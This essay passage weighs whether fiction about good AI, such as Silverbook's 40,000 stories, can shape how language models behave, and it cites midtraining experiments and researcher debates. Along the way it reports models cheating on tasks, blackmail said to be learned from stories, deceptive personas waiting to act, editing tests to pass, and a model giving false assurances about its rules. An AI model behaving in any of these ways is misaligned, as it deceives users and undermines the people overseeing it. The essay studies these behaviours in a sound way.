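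The biggest difference is that Disney wanted viewers to think better of the atom, while stories for models are about AI and are meant to change how those models behave. A closer human comparison is a child hearing stories about honest children. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who joined the same discussion, thinks people also start with vague identities and fill them in. A child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves. If that comparison is right, evidence from moral education would be more useful than evidence from atomic cartoons, and we could infer little about models from a cartoon's failure to change adults' opinions.

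### The arithmetic of dose

Silverbook's second collection contains 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, or about 400 million words in total. OpenAI estimates that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, which would make the collection about 533 million tokens. This may be slightly too high, because Tice and colleagues counted about 346 million tokens in 28,872 of the stories. That is about 12,000 tokens per story, which implies about 480 million for all 40,000.

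In Tice and colleagues' main experiment, the added documents made up about 1% of the training text. The table shows how close the 40,000 stories would come to that share, using the higher estimate. The figure for a modern corpus comes from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger model trained on 33 trillion tokens.

| Training text | Tokens | 1% of it | The stories' share | Stories needed for 1% |
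|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues' pretraining | 500 billion | 5 billion | 0.11% | 375,000 |
| DeepSeek's larger model | 33 trillion | 330 billion | 0.0016% | about 25 million |
| Tice and colleagues' midtraining | 50 billion | 500 million | 1.1% | 37,500 |

The existing collection is large enough for a 50-billion-token midtraining stage, but it would have to be about 600 times larger to reach 1% of DeepSeek's text. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, AI Futures Project jokingly called for "one million stories", and the joke led to Silverbook's grant. A million stories as long as those in the collection would still be only 0.04% of DeepSeek's text.

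Stories posted online might not get in at all, because DeepSeek filters out web text that software has generated in batches or from templates.

But the influence of stories may depend on their share of the text about their subject, rather than their share of all text. A model presumably learns about cooking mostly from recipes, however much computer code it also trains on. By the same reasoning, the influence of stories about AI would depend mainly on how much other text about AI there is, and stories about an invented being would be the only text on their subject. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed number of documents is enough however large the corpus. They also found that models usually reached their final scores fairly early in midtraining, so fewer documents might have worked as well.

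### The case for writing the stories

Silverbook announced the plan for the second collection in *Silicon morality plays the hyperstition progress report 1*, where he wrote that he didn't really expect it to work, but that it seemed "relatively cheap" and worth trying. He later called his $5,000 grant a useful "drop in the bucket" towards the cost of generating about a billion tokens. At more than $5,000 per billion tokens, filling 1% of DeepSeek's corpus would cost more than $1.65 million, which a large company could afford but a hobbyist could not. Generating enough fiction for midtraining would cost far less.

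A developer can train models with and without the stories, compare them, and stop using the stories if they make no difference. General Dynamics had no comparable way to decide whether to print another half a million comics.

The best argument for fiction is still the one behind Anthropic's stories, that narration can give an AI's reasons. Tice and colleagues' good-AI documents often described an AI that considered a harmful option and rejected it. The researchers suspect this is partly why adding those documents worked better than removing text about AI, which left the model with almost no examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation. On this view, a story is less useful for training if the AI is never tempted.

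*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect support for showing over telling. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and wrote documents about AI dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing out the work fairly. They trained models on these documents, then on examples of five of the charter's seven rules. The documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed dispatchers applying those two rules with general descriptions of the same length.

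A story is a kind of worked example, so this favours stories over statements of principle. It also suggests that writers may have to anticipate the situations an AI will face, whereas much of the hope for training stories was that they would help in situations nobody had anticipated.

### Would later training swamp the stories?

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team but was speaking for himself, argued in June 2025 that post-training overwhelms whatever a model picks up from discussions of AI risk. In his simplified picture, a model can adopt a good persona or a bad one, and more text about misaligned AI shifts the odds between them by "a couple bits", each of which doubles or halves the odds. If post-training alone made the good persona a million times more likely than the bad one, it would matter little whether frightening text lowered that by two bits, to 250,000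 times, or friendly stories raised it by two bits, to four million.

AI Futures Project agrees that post-training matters more. It points out that Claude seems to share Anthropic's interest in altruism and animal rights, although most internet text comes from people who care less about them. It also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on invented documents saying that Claude constantly cheats on tasks cheated more than one trained on documents saying that it never does. But the cheating fell sharply after every kind of later training that addressed the model's behaviour.

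Vivek Hebbar, who co-wrote an essay on when training changes a model's goals, replied that training may not update the odds as neatly as Hubinger's picture implies. He thought the argument reduced the worry by a factor of two at best, and wanted research on how well early biases survive. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, worried that intense pressure could entrench something unpleasant, such as a persona that lives under constant surveillance and is skilled at doublethink.

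*Alignment midtraining for animals* gives the most convincing reply. An honest assistant and a deceptive one waiting for an opportunity may give identical answers throughout post-training, in which case rewarding those answers can't favour either one. In Hubinger's terms, post-training would then shift the odds between them by zero bits, and a small influence from text used earlier in training could decide which one the developer gets.

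Baines and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training one model on the documents about the fair charter and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both models on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and profit always favoured the same crew. In later cases where the charter and profit favoured different crews, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. So earlier documents can determine how a model acts in situations that later training doesn't cover.

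However, when the researchers replaced 164 of the practice examples with ones that favoured profit, the charter model's figure fell from 90% to 13%, despite its 190 million tokens of documents. The number of tokens is therefore a poor guide to influence, since a few clear examples late in training can outweigh much more earlier text. The experiment used an invented task and mostly one training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect AI companies to have better methods than theirs.

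Real post-training probably contains such contrary examples. Sam Marks of Anthropic predicted this problem in the discussion of *the void*. Because developers can't check everything, they sometimes reward a model for cheating, which contradicts any story about its good character. He suggested that developers could check better or persuade the model that what it did was consistent with being good, though he called the second kind of approach "a bit crazy". He also pointed out that users can tell a model anything, including that they are its enemies.

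Hubinger and Marks co-wrote the 2026 study in which Kutasov and colleagues found that stories reduced misbehaviour. This doesn't necessarily mean that either changed his mind, as Marks had already said that presenting AI as good might help a bit. But it is no longer reasonable to assume that later training always erases the effect of stories.

### A capable system would not need the stories

In *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, Simon Lermen argues that a very capable AI could work out that power is useful. A model that understands programming can see that it could pass a test by editing it, even if it has never read a story about cheating. An AI with almost any ambitious goal could likewise see that more power would help. Removing every story about evil robots from its training text would not prevent this, because the AI could learn the same thing from the Spanish conquest of the Americas.

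Lermen's point is a good objection to the idea that AI would be harmless if people stopped writing about dangerous AI. It is a weaker objection to friendly fiction, because an AI could know that something would work without being inclined to do it, just as an accountant can know how to embezzle money without wanting to. Lermen describes an AI that already has a goal in conflict with human interests, and friendly fiction is meant to make such a goal less likely.

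Lermen doubts that stories in training data would reliably shape how a model behaves. Models learn to imitate millions of characters, and users can already talk them out of the one the developer chose. A superhuman AI would have to stay in character indefinitely, including when it had a real chance to take over. AI Futures Project compares depending on training text to riding in a self-driving car whose destination is set by the sum of all human writing. Both objections apply to relying on stories alone, which Silverbook has not proposed. Lermen thinks adding positive stories is "possibly marginally useful", though he expects many of them to be naive, because a realistic good future with AI is hard to imagine.

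### False descriptions

Silverbook worried that telling a model it is an angelic being would confuse it. A commenter on *Special persona training hyperstition progress report 2* suggested keeping the angel as an accurate metaphor, with a server farm as the silicon circle humanity used to summon it.

A participant in the forum discussion *Examples of self fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* replied more generally that if the training works, the documents become true, because they have produced the kind of model they describe. This is a reasonable answer for a claim such as "the assistant does not blackmail people", but not for a claim that the assistant is an angel, which training could not make true. The answer also fails if the training only partly works. Baines and colleagues' charter model kept endorsing the charter after it had mostly stopped following it. Such a model would give its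 users sincere-sounding but false assurances.

Stories could also mislead a model about the past. janus discussed Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot persona that behaved badly in public. If developers punish later models for mentioning Sydney, those models may learn to hide what they know. janus would prefer a model that acknowledges Sydney's influence and chooses to behave differently. This gives writers a reason to include AIs that know about earlier failures, instead of inventing a world in which every AI has always been kind.

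### Blaming the writers

In May 2026, The Next Web ran the headline *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI*. Lermen objects that this kind of explanation shifts responsibility from the company to novelists and critics of AI companies, and pressures them to keep quiet. Most of them had no idea anyone would train an AI on their work. The company chose the text and built the model, so he would hold it responsible even if the explanation were correct.

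He is right that AI companies are responsible for filtering their data and that people should not stop discussing the risks. A commenter who thought the effect was probably real agreed on both points. AI Futures Project also prefers filtering, and adds that one more scenario about dangerous AI contributes very little to what already exists. The same is true of one more friendly story on the web, so an individual writer has little reason to feel guilty about writing the first or useful for writing the second.

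People who write friendly fiction can defend it without accusing anyone else of having caused the blackmail.

### Who chooses the values

Silverbook took the principles for his angel stories from Anthropic's constitution, which he called a "decent starting place" but not a complete solution to moral philosophy. A company's values could therefore reach other companies' models through stories the company did not write. Disney's viewers could see General Dynamics' name on the posters and discount the message, but people who ask a chatbot for advice usually don't know which stories it was trained on.

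Tice and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad intentions could use the technique, but note that the same is true of every method of shaping a model's values. Claude's apparent interest in animal rights suggests that a model can pick up its developer's outlook without any fiction. Stories may be easier to inspect than other kinds of training if the developer publishes them, as Silverbook has.

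Even people who agree that AI should be trustworthy disagree about what a trustworthy AI would do. Suppose an AI in a story discovers that its employer is hiding evidence from a drug regulator. A human hero would report it. Marks argues that an AI perhaps should not, because nobody can yet be sure that its values are good, and it may be safer for AIs to act predictably and never hide anything from the people overseeing them. He is not confident about this, and adds that an AI trained to avoid what it believes is right may come to think of itself as less moral. A writer has to choose one ending, and training an AI on 40,000 stories with the same ending would teach it one side of an unsettled argument.

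Checking the stories is also harder than checking a film. The FBI could watch its episodes of *The Mickey Mouse Club* and send Disney a list of changes. One person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need about 13 years to finish Silverbook's 400 million words, so another language model would probably have to do most of the checking.
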